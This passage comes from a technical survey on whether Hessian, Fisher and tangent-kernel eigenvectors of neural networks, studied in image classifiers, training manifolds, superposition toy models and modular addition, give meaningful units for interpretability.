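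Real gradients only roughly satisfy the second step. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, compared gradients in several kinds of network. The cosine between the gradients of the same class score on two different inputs was around 0.67, while for two different class scores it was near zero. In their model, each gradient is the sum of a part that all inputs share and a remainder, and a cosine of 0.67 means that the shared part holds two-thirds of the squared length. The shared parts produce the outliers and the remainders go into the bulk. If the gradients agree only among images of the same class, each class can add C − 1 dimensions, for a total of C(C − 1), the size of Papyan's third group. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) proposes that the agreement comes from neural collapse, a tendency late in training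 for the activations of all images in a class to concentrate around their average.

Fort and Ganguli's most important result for interpretability comes from a model that uses no images. They replaced the class scores and their gradients with random numbers with the observed clustering. With ten classes and 1,000 parameters, this random model also had nine outliers. They found the clustering in untrained networks too. The number of outliers is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned to recognise, because a softmax over C class scores can produce it before any learning.

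Now take three classes, let every input have probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and let the three gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The middle matrix has 2/9 on the diagonal and −1/9 everywhere else. G then has these eigenvectors:

- (g₁ − g₂)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/3
- (g₁ + g₂ − 2g₃)/√6, with eigenvalue 1/3
- (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/√3, with eigenvalue 0

The plane spanned by the first two directions has a clear meaning, because a step within it moves probability between the classes, while a step along the third direction does nothing. But the two eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, and a computer will return an arbitrary perpendicular pair. The natural directions for single classes are 2g₁ − g₂ − g₃ (the first class against the rest) and its two counterparts. These lie at 120 degrees to one another, like the three colours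 in the superposition example, so a perpendicular pair can include at most one of them.

Unequal probabilities remove the tie, but the eigenvectors then depend on which classes the network is uncertain between. Suppose half the images are ships, which the network classifies with certainty, and on the other half it gives cat and dog a probability of 1/2 each. The middle matrix is zero for the ships, so the ship class has no stiff direction, and the only one left is (g_cat − g_dog)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/4. Between two classes, the middle matrix scales with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an image split evenly between them and 0.0099 for one classified with 99% confidence, so the evenly split image contributes about 25 times as much.

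Two papers from 2026 explain the split between outliers and bulk without starting from classes. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives the split from the multiplication of weight matrices in an idealised deep network. If the matrices have rank r, the dominant group contains r² eigenvectors, which need not match the number of classes. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, starts from a nearby configuration with so much symmetry that many eigenvalues are equal. Moving from there to the actual network breaks the symmetry and splits these eigenvalues into clusters and outliers. (Similarly, the two eigenvalues in the three-class example must be equal because swapping classes changes nothing.) He applies the method to transformers, the architecture behind language models, among other networks.

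There is little direct evidence on transformers. A language model has one "class" for every token in its vocabulary, so a bound of C − 1 outliers allows tens of thousands or more and predicts little. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) uses ten iterations to estimate a rough spectral density for an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, but doesn't count outliers. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) treats it as a hypothesis that a transformer's top Hessian directions align with predictive features, since a transformer can mix features and add unrelated directions of high curvature.

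### Steps along the stiff directions

Vigna and Bontemps moved the weights of their ResNet-50 by 0.02 in both directions along each top eigenvector and recorded how the accuracy on each class changed per unit of distance. For the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the scores were +3.7 for cat, +3.5 for frog, +2.0 for dog, −1.2 for plane and −1.6 for horse. With cat as the target, the selectivity score from the first section is at most 3.7/12.0, or 0.31, even if the other five classes didn't change. The eigenvector contrasts cat, frog and dog with plane and horse, a grouping with no evident theme. The fourth eigenvector is easier to interpret, with scores of +1.6 for cat and −1.9 for dog.

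Cat and dog were also the two classes on which the network was least accurate, as one would expect if curvature follows uncertainty.

Combinations of the directions were more useful. Vigna and Bontemps searched for mixtures of the nine directions that would help the weak classes, took a small step, recomputed the eigenvectors and repeated. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 76.1% on cats and from 69.0% to 74.9% on dogs. It fell by 6.5 points on horses and by 0.2 points overall. The subspace therefore gives some control over the classes, even though its individual eigenvectors mix them.

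They also claim that information about the classes is concentrated in these nine directions, but their evidence is weaker. They took 20 random steps perpendicular to the nine, covering a distance of 2.0, and found that no class changed by more than 0.2 points. But a random direction in a space of 23.6 million dimensions has on average only 0.00004% of its squared length in any given nine-dimensional subspace, so a walk in completely random directions would have been almost the same. The experiment shows that typical directions have almost no effect, but it does not test whether some particular directions in the bulk matter.

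Another of their experiments suggests that some bulk directions do contain information about the classes. After improving the weak classes, they fine-tuned the network for 15 epochs (passes through the data) and removed the part of every update that lay in the top nine directions. Accuracy fell from 76.1% back to 71.0% on cats and from 74.9% to 71.5% on dogs. They attribute the drop to the top subspace rotating during each epoch, since they recomputed it only once per epoch, but class information in the bulk would explain the drop equally well.

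The stability of top eigenspaces across training runs is hard to interpret. In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) computed the Hessian of one layer at a time for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two networks trained from different random starts have nearly perpendicular weights, but the top eigenspaces of their corresponding layers overlapped strongly. The overlap was greatest when the number of eigenvectors equalled the layer's number of outputs, which was 120 in one example.

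Their own explanation makes this overlap less promising for interpretability. Each top eigenvector is roughly a product of two vectors, v and u. The vector v is the main direction in the layer's inputs, and it lies close to the average input because the inputs come from a ReLU, which never outputs negative numbers. The vector u is a direction in the layer's outputs. If a layer has m outputs, the top m eigenvectors share the same v, and their m u's are perpendicular, so they always span the whole output space. The overlap between two networks is then (v · v′)², the squared cosine between their main input directions. The subspace that reproduces best thus reflects the average input to the layer and has no specific connection to the classes. Consistent with this, the structure is often weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network and makes the average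 input less dominant.

### Whether training happens in the small subspace

Even if the stiff directions are hard to interpret one by one, they might still be where a network learns. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained a network with two layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At each step they measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the subspace spanned by the Hessian's top ten eigenvectors. The fraction started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. The subspace also stayed roughly the same for long periods, although the eigenvectors inside it sometimes rotated quickly, as the example with equal eigenvalues would suggest. Because training follows the gradient, they concluded that learning may happen mostly in this subspace.

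They had already shown in some of their results that the alignment can occur without meaningful content. They measured it with the cosine between the gradient g and the product Hg, which takes less computation than measuring it directly. On MNIST the cosine was about 0.96 with the correct labels and still 0.86 with random labels, which group images that have nothing visual in common. Fort and Ganguli's random model also reproduces the alignment, with 71% of the gradient's squared length in the top ten of 1,000 directions.

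Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the claim directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, each update follows the gradient on a small random batch of data. When they kept only the part of each update that lay in the dominant subspace, which is spanned by the Hessian's top eigenvectors, the training loss stopped falling. They saw similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimisers, and they call the alignment between the gradient and the dominant subspace spurious.

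The opposite projection, which removes the dominant part and keeps the bulk, still works. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks that switched to bulk-only updates followed the same loss curve as under ordinary SGD. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same split when several copies of a network train separately and average their weights from time to time. (The word "bulk" can mislead here. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training confined to a bulk subspace fails, but its bulk comes from a different matrix, the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones.)

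It may seem impossible for nearly all of the gradient to lie in directions where no progress occurs. A loss with one stiff parameter u and one sloppy parameter v shows how it can happen:

L = ½(100u² + v²).

Training starts at u = 0.1 and v = 1, where each term contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along u. With a learning rate of 0.02, updates along u alone move u back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1, and the loss stays at 1. Updates along v alone shrink v by 2% each, and after 100 of them the loss is 0.51. The gradient is large along u because the valley is steep in that direction, but the updates only move from one wall to the other.

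For this kind of loss, a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ lowers the loss only if the learning rate is below 2/λ, which is 0.02 for u and 2 for v. Between those values, the stiff part of the update raises the loss and the sloppy part lowers it. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives similar conditions for each of the two subspaces when the gradients are noisy. *BSFA* (2025) tested the same idea in a real network by rescaling the two parts of each update. The size of the bulk part had a marked effect on how fast the loss fell, while the size of the dominant part had little effect.

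A large gradient along a stiff direction therefore doesn't show that the network is storing anything there. Eigenvalues measure how sensitive the current predictions are to a change, while the lasting changes, at least in the later part of training, go mostly in other directions, so the top eigenvectors are not a summary of what the network learned. The experiments are less informative about the beginning of training, because most of them switch to projected updates after a period of ordinary SGD. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* also tried bulk-only updates from the start, which gave promising results at small learning rates but often diverged early at larger ones. The result also doesn't make the bulk a good place to look for units, since the bulk is almost the whole parameter space.

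### The pragmascope proposal

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed building a "pragmascope", an instrument that would take in a trained network and list the abstractions it uses. People discussing this idea suggested treating the narrowest directions of the loss landscape (the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues) as meaningful units. A related proposal was to compute, for each of these directions, the small change in the training data that would move the trained parameters along it. If the direction stood for a concept, the change in the data might show which one.

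In an informal trial on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a few images that the network got wrong or barely got right dominated all the effects. This is expected, because the factor p(1 − p) gives far more weight to images the network is unsure about than to those it classifies confidently. Reweighting the images could compensate, but it would change the matrix and its eigenvectors, so the choice of weights would need its own justification.

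Another limitation is that Papyan's outliers in an image classifier correspond to classes and pairs of classes, which the researcher already knows from the labels. A pragmascope would be most useful for finding concepts that nobody labelled, such as fur or wheels, but none of the experiments on classifiers has found an outlier for such a concept.

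## Networks trained on natural data: sloppy spectra and low-dimensional training paths

Below the class outliers at the top of an image classifier's spectrum, the remaining eigenvalues often span many powers of ten, as they do in fitted models of biology. *Jeffrey's prior sampling of deep sigmoidal networks* (2017) was an early attempt to apply sloppy-model theory to deep networks, using networks that reconstruct images of MNIST digits. Since then, a group of machine-learning researchers and physicists, including James Sethna, has argued that this wide spread comes largely from the data.

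### Correlated inputs and stiff weights

In the two-parameter model, the Hessian contained only the correlations between the inputs. This is true of any linear model with squared error, and natural inputs are strongly correlated. Take a row of four pixels, each with mean zero and variance 1. Neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, pixels two apart 0.81 and pixels three apart 0.73. A linear model with one weight per pixel then has these Hessian eigenvectors:

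- (0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49), with eigenvalue 3.53
- (0.65, 0.28, −0.28, −0.65), with eigenvalue 0.31
- (0.51, −0.49, −0.49, 0.51), with eigenvalue 0.10
- (0.28, −0.65, 0.65, −0.28), with eigenvalue 0.06

These directions are easy to name: overall brightness, left against right, ends against middle, and a fine alternating pattern. But they describe the images rather than what the model has learned about them. The targets don't enter the matrix, so a model trained to detect cats would have the same eigenvectors as one trained to detect ships.

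Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found a similar spectrum in typical classification datasets. After a sharp initial drop, each eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix is smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor, over a very wide range. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix of a network trained on such data have the same kind of spectrum. Networks trained on inputs that lack this spectrum don't show it in these matrices, and they generalise poorly. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, plot similar spectra for text and for recordings of birds. The text spectrum was computed from activations of BERT, a language model, so it partly reflects that network as well as the text.

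Yang and colleagues explain the inheritance with an upper bound on the eigenvalues of each layer's block of the Fisher matrix. The gradient of an output with respect to a layer's weights is a product of the activations entering the layer and a signal from the later layers. If the activations have a sloppy spectrum, the layer's Fisher block must have one too. In the bound, each eigenvalue of the activations' correlation matrix appears once for every output of the layer, multiplied by a constant and by the squared sizes of the later weight matrices. The bound doesn't identify the eigenvectors.

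They also counted the eigenvalues above a threshold that depends on the amount of training data, and found 2,429 in a fully connected network with about 0.8 million parameters, or 0.3%. *Learning Capacity* (2023) defines effective dimension differently, using a quantity modelled on heat capacity, and reports values of about 2% of the weights for many networks. Both are small fractions of the weights, but 2,429 directions are far more than the nine or so class outliers.

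*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) objects to defining sloppiness by Fisher eigenvalues whose logarithms are evenly spaced, because a trivial model can have such a spectrum. For example, measuring three unrelated quantities with instruments whose error variances are 1, 10 and 100 gives Fisher eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, but the model is no simpler than its three parameters suggest. The paper proposes calling a model sloppy only if it predicts as though it had fewer parameters than it has, a definition that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

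### Comparing 151,407 models by their predictions

If natural data shape the Fisher matrices of different networks in similar ways, the networks might also learn in similar ways. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, tested this by training 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, optimiser, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and random seed. The networks had between 0.3 million and 43.9 million parameters and included fully connected, convolutional and transformer-like designs. Saving each one at about 70 points during training gave 151,407 models. (They had started with 3,120 configurations and left out those that failed to train, so the results describe successful training.)

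Networks with different architectures have no weights in common, so the comparison uses predictions. Each model assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. Nine of the ten are free, since they must sum to one, and a model is therefore a point in a prediction space with 450,000 dimensions. Intensive principal component analysis, or inPCA, looks for a few axes that describe the differences between these points:

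1. Measure how far apart each pair of models is. If two models assign probabilities p and q to the classes of one image, their Bhattacharyya distance on that image is −log Σ√(pq), summed over the classes. It is zero when they agree. Average it over all images.
2. Put the distances in a table with one row and one column per model, and centre the table so that every row and column sums to zero.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the table. Each one gives every model a coordinate, and the size of its eigenvalue shows how much of the differences between models it accounts for.

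Ordinary PCA amounts to the same procedure with squared straight-line distances. inPCA treats Bhattacharyya distances as squared lengths, but these lengths may not fit in flat space. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 to the correct one of two classes. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.112 between the first and second, 0.053 between the second and third, and 0.347 between the first and third. The corresponding lengths are 0.33, 0.23 and 0.59, which cannot form a flat triangle because 0.33 + 0.23 is less than 0.59. inPCA therefore allows some axes along which a difference reduces the squared length instead of adding to it. For CIFAR-10, the second axis is of this kind.

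The first three axes captured 76% of what Mao and colleagues call stress, meaning that the error in the rebuilt table was 24% of the table's overall size. The first fifty axes captured 98%. On test images, the first three captured 63% and the first fifty captured 95%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were 84% and 96%.

The networks also followed similar paths. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser. A large residual network took nearly the same path as a small one, but faster. Models that differed only in their random seed typically lay about 0.05 from their average at the same stage of training, compared with a distance of 1.15 between uniform guessing and perfect predictions. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path once they trained on the correct ones, but on test images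 they later left it and ended with more errors.

### What the axes mean

The first axis sorts models by their distance from perfect predictions, which is half the training loss. To interpret the first three axes together, Mao and colleagues built new axes from four points: uniform guessing, perfect predictions, an average of models early in training and an average of models late in training. When they left out stray models, these axes preserved the distances between models about as well as the original ones. Their suggested explanation is that all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. If predictions improved at the same rate for every image, the path would be the geodesic from uniform guessing to perfect predictions, but the observed paths are far from it.

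The axes are therefore readable, but they describe how much a network has learned and in what order, not concepts in the images. Two other results are consistent with this. Axes computed from 50 of the 50,000 training images still preserved most of the distances, which would be surprising if the axes depended on fine distinctions between images. In an experiment with artificial data, models from the same early moment of training did not lie on a low-dimensional manifold, although their complete paths did, so the few dimensions mostly capture the movement that the networks share.

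Training on random labels also produced low-dimensional paths, so these paths can arise even when the labels contain nothing learnable. A path's position can still reveal something about the task. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Mao (2025) extends the comparison to networks trained on different tasks, such as telling apart breeds of dog or kinds of reptile. The paths again occupy few dimensions, and the distances between them measure how similar the tasks are. These distances help interpret whole networks rather than parts of one.

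### The linear analysis

In their 2025 analysis, Mao and colleagues calculate the shape of the training manifold for linear regression. They assume more weights than training examples and input eigenvalues that fall by a constant factor, λᵢ = e^(−c(i−1)). The true weights and the initial weights are random, with standard deviations σ* and σ_w. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the learning rate, so the predictions move quickly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. With α = 0.5 and eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, ten steps remove 99.9% of the first error, 40% of the second and 5% of the third.

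Three quantities control the dimension of the manifold: the slope c of the input spectrum, the ratio σ*/σ_w and the number of training steps T. The main result concerns the eigenvalues one gets from PCA on all the points along many training paths. Apart from a correction that fades with longer training, the i-th eigenvalue divided by the largest is at most

4ρ^(−(i−1)) + σ_w²/(α‖y‖²),

where ‖y‖² is the total squared size of the targets. The number ρ is greater than 1 and depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest input eigenvalues. The first term comes from the targets that all the networks share, and it falls geometrically. The second comes from the random initial weights and sets a floor. (The formula covers the leading eigenvalues, up to about i = ln(2αT)/c. Beyond that point the second term falls too, at the rate set by the data.)

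With 50 examples, c = 0.2, σ*² = 2, σ_w² = 0.1, α = 0.5 and T = 50, ρ is about 1.5 and ‖y‖² about 11, so the eleventh eigenvalue is at most 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 of the first. If the initial weights vary as much as the true ones, so that σ_w² = 2, the limit rises to 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, so small initial weights help keep the manifold thin. Sloppier data move ρ closer to 1, which slows the fall of the first term, but they also make the floor start to fall earlier. The bound is loose, since the target part fell about twice as fast as the bound implies in the paper's numerical tests. When σ* was more than about nine times σ_w, three dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance.

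To see how far this applies to deep networks, they trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and computed inPCA axes from only those classifiers. For linear and nonlinear models together, these axes did nearly as well as axes computed from all the models, the first two of which capture 71% of the stress. The agreement is only partial, since the match was worse for the nonlinear networks alone and the linear classifiers never fitted the training images perfectly. It still makes the manifold weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a linear classifier on raw pixels has no hidden neurons, yet its predictions move along much the same axes.

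### Data, starting point and network

A biological model has a thin manifold because its equations can't produce most sets of predictions. A large network can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so Mao and colleagues conclude in the linear analysis that its training manifold is thin because of the task.

The earlier experiments with artificial data complicate this. Mao and colleagues generated one set of inputs with a sloppy spectrum and another with equal variance in every direction, and a random network supplied the labels. When training started near uniform guessing, the paths were low-dimensional for both sets, with at least 87% of the stress in ten dimensions. Sloppy inputs are therefore not necessary, and a shared starting point explains part of the effect. With ten different starting points, ten dimensions still captured 85%, but the paths merged quickly only when the inputs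 were sloppy. (The linear analysis cites these experiments as showing that distant starting points give a manifold that is not low-dimensional, which is stronger than the 85% suggests.)

The evidence that the data causes sloppiness is stronger for the Fisher matrix, whose spectrum stopped being sloppy when Yang and colleagues removed the sloppy spectrum from the inputs. The network also contributes, since the sizes of its weight matrices enter Yang and colleagues' bound and its softmax produces the class outliers. *Does the Geometry of the Data Control the Geometry of Neural Predictions?* (Cowlagi and Chaudhari, 2022) studies the same relation between the two spectra and uses it to develop a method for shrinking networks.

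### From predictions back to weights

Networks can follow the same path in prediction space but different paths in weight space. If we copy a network and shuffle the copy's hidden neurons, together with their weights, the two networks make the same predictions and continue to do so when trained on the same batches. But an update that changes the first neuron in one network may change the 700th in the other, so in a wide network the two updates can be nearly perpendicular. Mao and colleagues found that the weights of networks with the same architecture but different random starts did not lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. The share of variance in the top few dimensions fell in proportion to the number of starts.

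The weights of a single network often follow a low-dimensional path during training. In one small network that solves a physics equation, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) finds that the first principal component explains 79.7% of the variance in the weights and the second explains 12.5%. These percentages need a baseline, such as a long random walk in many dimensions, which has about 61% of its variance in the first component and 15% in the second although its steps have no preferred direction. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), which cites the shared manifold as evidence that training has low-dimensional structure, also points to earlier work comparing training paths with random walks.

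Mao's thesis favours prediction space because working there avoids the complicated map from weights to functions, but finding a parameter direction requires that map. For a small weight change δ, the predictions change by Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. J differs between networks and changes during training, so turning an inPCA axis into a parameter direction would mean choosing a network and a point in its training, then finding a δ for which Jδ points along the axis. Many choices of δ would work, since adding a sloppy direction to δ barely changes Jδ, and choosing the shortest one would make the answer depend on the coordinates again. For the first axis, the resulting weight change would improve the predictions on most images at once, which is the opposite of a selective unit.

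## Toy networks with known features: when eigenvectors recover them and when they mix them

When an eigenvector of a large network has no evident theme, it may be a poor unit of analysis, or it may represent something people haven't recognised. Nobody can tell which without already knowing the network's features. Researchers know the features of some small networks trained on artificial tasks, because they either chose the features themselves or worked out how the network solves the task. They can then check whether the eigenvectors match those features.

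### Two networks with known features

The standard example is the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It receives a list x of n features, most of them zero, squeezes the list into m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b holds one constant per output and the loss is the average squared difference between y and x. Each feature has one column of W, which is its direction among the m numbers. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these columns. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains, the entries off the diagonal measure how much the features interfere.

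When features are rarely zero, the network with five features and m = 2 gives perpendicular directions to the two most important features and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that at most m features can have mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

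Researchers also agree fairly well on this network's mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats each mechanism as a matrix with one column of W and zeros elsewhere, because the network needs that column only when the matching feature is active.

The other example is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 29, the answer to 20 + 15 is 6. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, meaning that they first fit the training examples perfectly and only later improve suddenly on unseen examples.

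The features here are waves. A simple network with one hidden layer turns the inputs a and b into cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), plus shifts, for frequencies k from 1 to 14. Each hidden neuron adds two such waves and squares the result. Writing A and B for the two angles, the square contains

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B),

so the network now has waves in a + b. Its score for a possible answer q is, up to scale, the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29) over all 14 frequencies. This sum is 14 when q is right and −0.5 when q is wrong. The unwanted terms roughly cancel because different neurons have different shifts.

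*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives weights for this solution exactly. In trained networks, each neuron specialises in a single frequency, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how the random starting weights determine which one. Transformers use far fewer frequencies, three to eight in work by Nanda and colleagues cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), experiments that remove the waves or keep only them are strong evidence that generalisation depends on the waves, but it is less clear why training finds them.

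### The tangent kernel and its parameter directions

Let J again hold the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, with one row per input and one column per weight (for now, the network has one output). JᵀJ has a row and a column for every weight. The empirical neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, has a row and a column for every input. Each entry of K is the dot product of the gradients on two inputs, so it is large when the same weight change would strongly alter the output on both. Deep-learning theorists define features through this kernel, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) calls the definition precise but of limited interpretability.

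The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and each eigenvector of one gives an eigenvector of the other:

1. Let a be an eigenvector of K with length 1, so that JJᵀa = λa.
2. Multiply both sides by Jᵀ. This gives JᵀJ(Jᵀa) = λ(Jᵀa), so Jᵀa is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue.
3. The squared length of Jᵀa is aᵀJJᵀa = λ. The parameter direction v = Jᵀa/√λ therefore has length 1.

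For example, if a network has three weights and its gradients on two inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), then K is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Up to length, the eigenvector (1, 1) of K gives the parameter direction (1, 2, 1), and (1, −1) gives (1, 0, −1). The remaining direction, (1, −1, 1), changes neither output and has eigenvalue 0.

The duality also simplifies the perturbation test. Since Jv = √λ·a, a small step ε along v changes the outputs by ε√λ·a. The entries of a therefore show the relative amount by which the output changes on each input, so a researcher can read off the effect of a parameter direction without perturbing the network.

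With squared error, JᵀJ divided by the number of inputs is the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the top eigenvectors of K correspond to the stiff directions of the earlier sections. With a softmax loss, the Fisher matrix has the curvature matrix A between Jᵀ and J. K omits A, so its eigenvectors generally give different directions from those of the Fisher matrix.

### Do the kernel's eigenvectors match the waves?

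Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposed that the top eigenvectors of K track the features a network has learned. An exact theory describes how K governs training when the weights barely move, but Lin's networks fall outside it, so support for the proposal has to come from experiments. Networks that satisfy the theory's assumptions don't grok modular addition, according to *Grokking modular arithmetic*.

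A network with C outputs has C × C kernel entries for every pair of inputs, and Lin reduces these entries to an ordinary matrix in two ways. The per-class kernel uses the gradients of one output at a time, and its eigenvectors have one entry per input. The flattened kernel stacks all the outputs into one matrix, and its eigenvectors have one entry for each combination of input and output. For addition with p = 29, there are 841 pairs of numbers and 29 possible answers, so the per-class kernel has 841 rows and the flattened one has 24,389.

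The first test used a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 70% of the pairs. The per-class eigenvalues, averaged over classes, form two groups of 56, each ending in a sharp drop. A group size of 56 fits the theory because each family of waves, such as the waves in a, contains 14 cosines and 14 sines, so two families make 56.

Lin then measured how much of each family lies in the space spanned by a group's eigenvectors. The score is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of directions, and 28 means the whole family lies in that space. The first group scored 27.54 for waves in a and 0.13 for waves in a + b. The second scored 0.27 for waves in a and 26.53 for waves in a + b. Lin concludes that the first group contains the waves in a and in b, and the second those in a + b and a − b. Random directions scored about 1.8, close to the 28 × 56/841 = 1.9 expected by chance.

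The second group is better evidence of learning, because the first is there before training. The first layer's part of the kernel contains the dot product of the two inputs, which counts how many of the numbers a and b they share. If K were only this count, multiplying it by any list that depends on a alone and averages zero would multiply the list by 29, and the same is true of b. There are 28 independent lists of each kind, so an untrained network already has a group of 56 equal eigenvalues. The second group's match with waves in a + b is poor at the start and improves smoothly during training, fastest around the time grokking begins.

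A match between spaces also doesn't show that the network uses waves, because the same space contains functions that aren't waves. The 28 waves in a can be combined to make any function of a that averages zero over the 29 values, including "is a equal to 5?" (minus its average). Likewise, the space of waves in a + b contains "is the answer 7?" (minus its average). The scores do show that the second group depends on a + b and a − b. The presence of a − b is informative because the task doesn't need it and squaring produces it.

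The individual eigenvectors don't reveal the waves either, because the eigenvalues within a group are almost equal and the computer returns arbitrary mixtures of waves. Lin attributes the almost equal eigenvalues to a symmetry of the task, whose structure stays the same when 1 is added to every a. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin separated the waves by sorting directions within the first group by how little they change when a or b increases by 1, but choosing what to sort by required knowing that a and b were the right variables.

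Lin also tried to identify these sorted directions without using the known answer. A program started from a random input and adjusted it to increase its score on one direction. For a wave of frequency k, the result had k peaks, so someone who knew nothing about the network could have recognised it as a wave.

### Layer by layer, and in a language model

The transformer is a stricter test because it uses only a few frequencies. In Lin's main run it used two, 1 and 12, so the relevant space for each family has only four dimensions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) and no longer contains every function of the inputs.

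Lin computed a separate kernel for each set of weights because the kernels differ in size by orders of magnitude and the largest would dominate the total. For the attention weights and the first MLP matrix, the top five eigenvectors contained almost all of the waves in a and b, with scores of 3.86 and 3.89 out of 4. For the final matrix, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each answer, the top five instead contained the waves in a + b, with a score of 3.97. The second MLP matrix had waves in a and b among its top five eigenvectors and waves in a + b among the next four. The separate kernels therefore show roughly where the network converts one kind of wave into the other, which a single kernel for the whole network would not show.

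For the last two of these matrices, the gradients add little, and the method rediscovers activation directions. Lin's formulas show that each per-class kernel for these matrices is a constant times the matrix of dot products between activations. Its eigenvectors are therefore the ones PCA would find in those activations without subtracting the mean.

Four more training runs gave the same general pattern with weaker matches, especially in networks that had not fully learned the task. In the run with 67% accuracy on unseen examples, the final matrix scored 4.36 out of 8 for waves in a + b. The eigenvalues in these runs usually had no sharp drops, so a researcher who didn't know the number of frequencies would have struggled to decide how many eigenvectors to keep.

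Lin's largest test used Gemma-3-270M, a Google language model with about 270 million parameters, on passages from children's stories. Storing J for a model this size is impractical. With 1,000 passages, 100 million weights and 100 outputs, it would take 40,000 gigabytes. The Lanczos algorithm avoids this because it uses only products of K with a list of numbers a, which can be computed as J(Jᵀa) without storing either matrix. To avoid handling every token in the vocabulary, Lin computed gradients of the final hidden layer and converted the result using the output matrix.

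The features were grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. Lin scored each eigenvector by the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline was the same number of PCA directions from the activations. In three repetitions with new passages, the best eigenvector beat the best PCA direction in 36 of 41 comparisons. The margins ranged from almost zero for punctuation to 0.09 for infinitives (0.98 against 0.89).

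This is a fair comparison with PCA, but weaker evidence that the eigenvectors are grammatical units. Lin lists twenty passages for a "noun" direction in layer 15. The next word is a noun in nineteen and a proper noun in the twentieth. But seventeen of the passages end in "the" or "her", so the direction might just detect those words. Testing passages in which a noun follows some other word would help distinguish the two explanations. Lin also selected the best eigenvectors using grammatical labels chosen beforehand and measured only correlation. The experiments don't move the weights along the corresponding parameter directions, so they don't test selectivity beyond the small steps where the kernel applies.

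### When eigenvectors separate mechanisms

In the earlier version of the paper, Lin also tested the toy model of superposition, where single eigenvectors did match single features. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ can match features in superposition because the features overlap in activation space, while the eigenvectors are perpendicular in weight space, which has more dimensions.

The three colours from the first section show the difference. Let their arrows be the columns of W, with b = 0, and suppose only red is on, with strength 1. The output for red is then 1 and the other outputs are zero. The gradient of the red output is twice the red arrow in the red column and zero in the other two. This is twice the red mechanism as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* defines it. The other colours work the same way. The three mechanisms occupy different columns, so they are perpendicular in the space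 of six weights even though the arrows are 120 degrees apart in the plane.

If red, green and blue are on in 50%, 30% and 20% of inputs, and never together, the Fisher matrix for squared error has eigenvalues 2, 1.2 and 0.8, and each eigenvector is exactly one colour's mechanism. Two changes would break this match. If every colour is on equally often, the three eigenvalues are all 4/3, and the eigenvectors can be any perpendicular mixtures of the three mechanisms. If red and green are on together, the gradient of the red output also has entries in the green column, so the gradients of different outputs overlap.

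### When eigenvectors mix them

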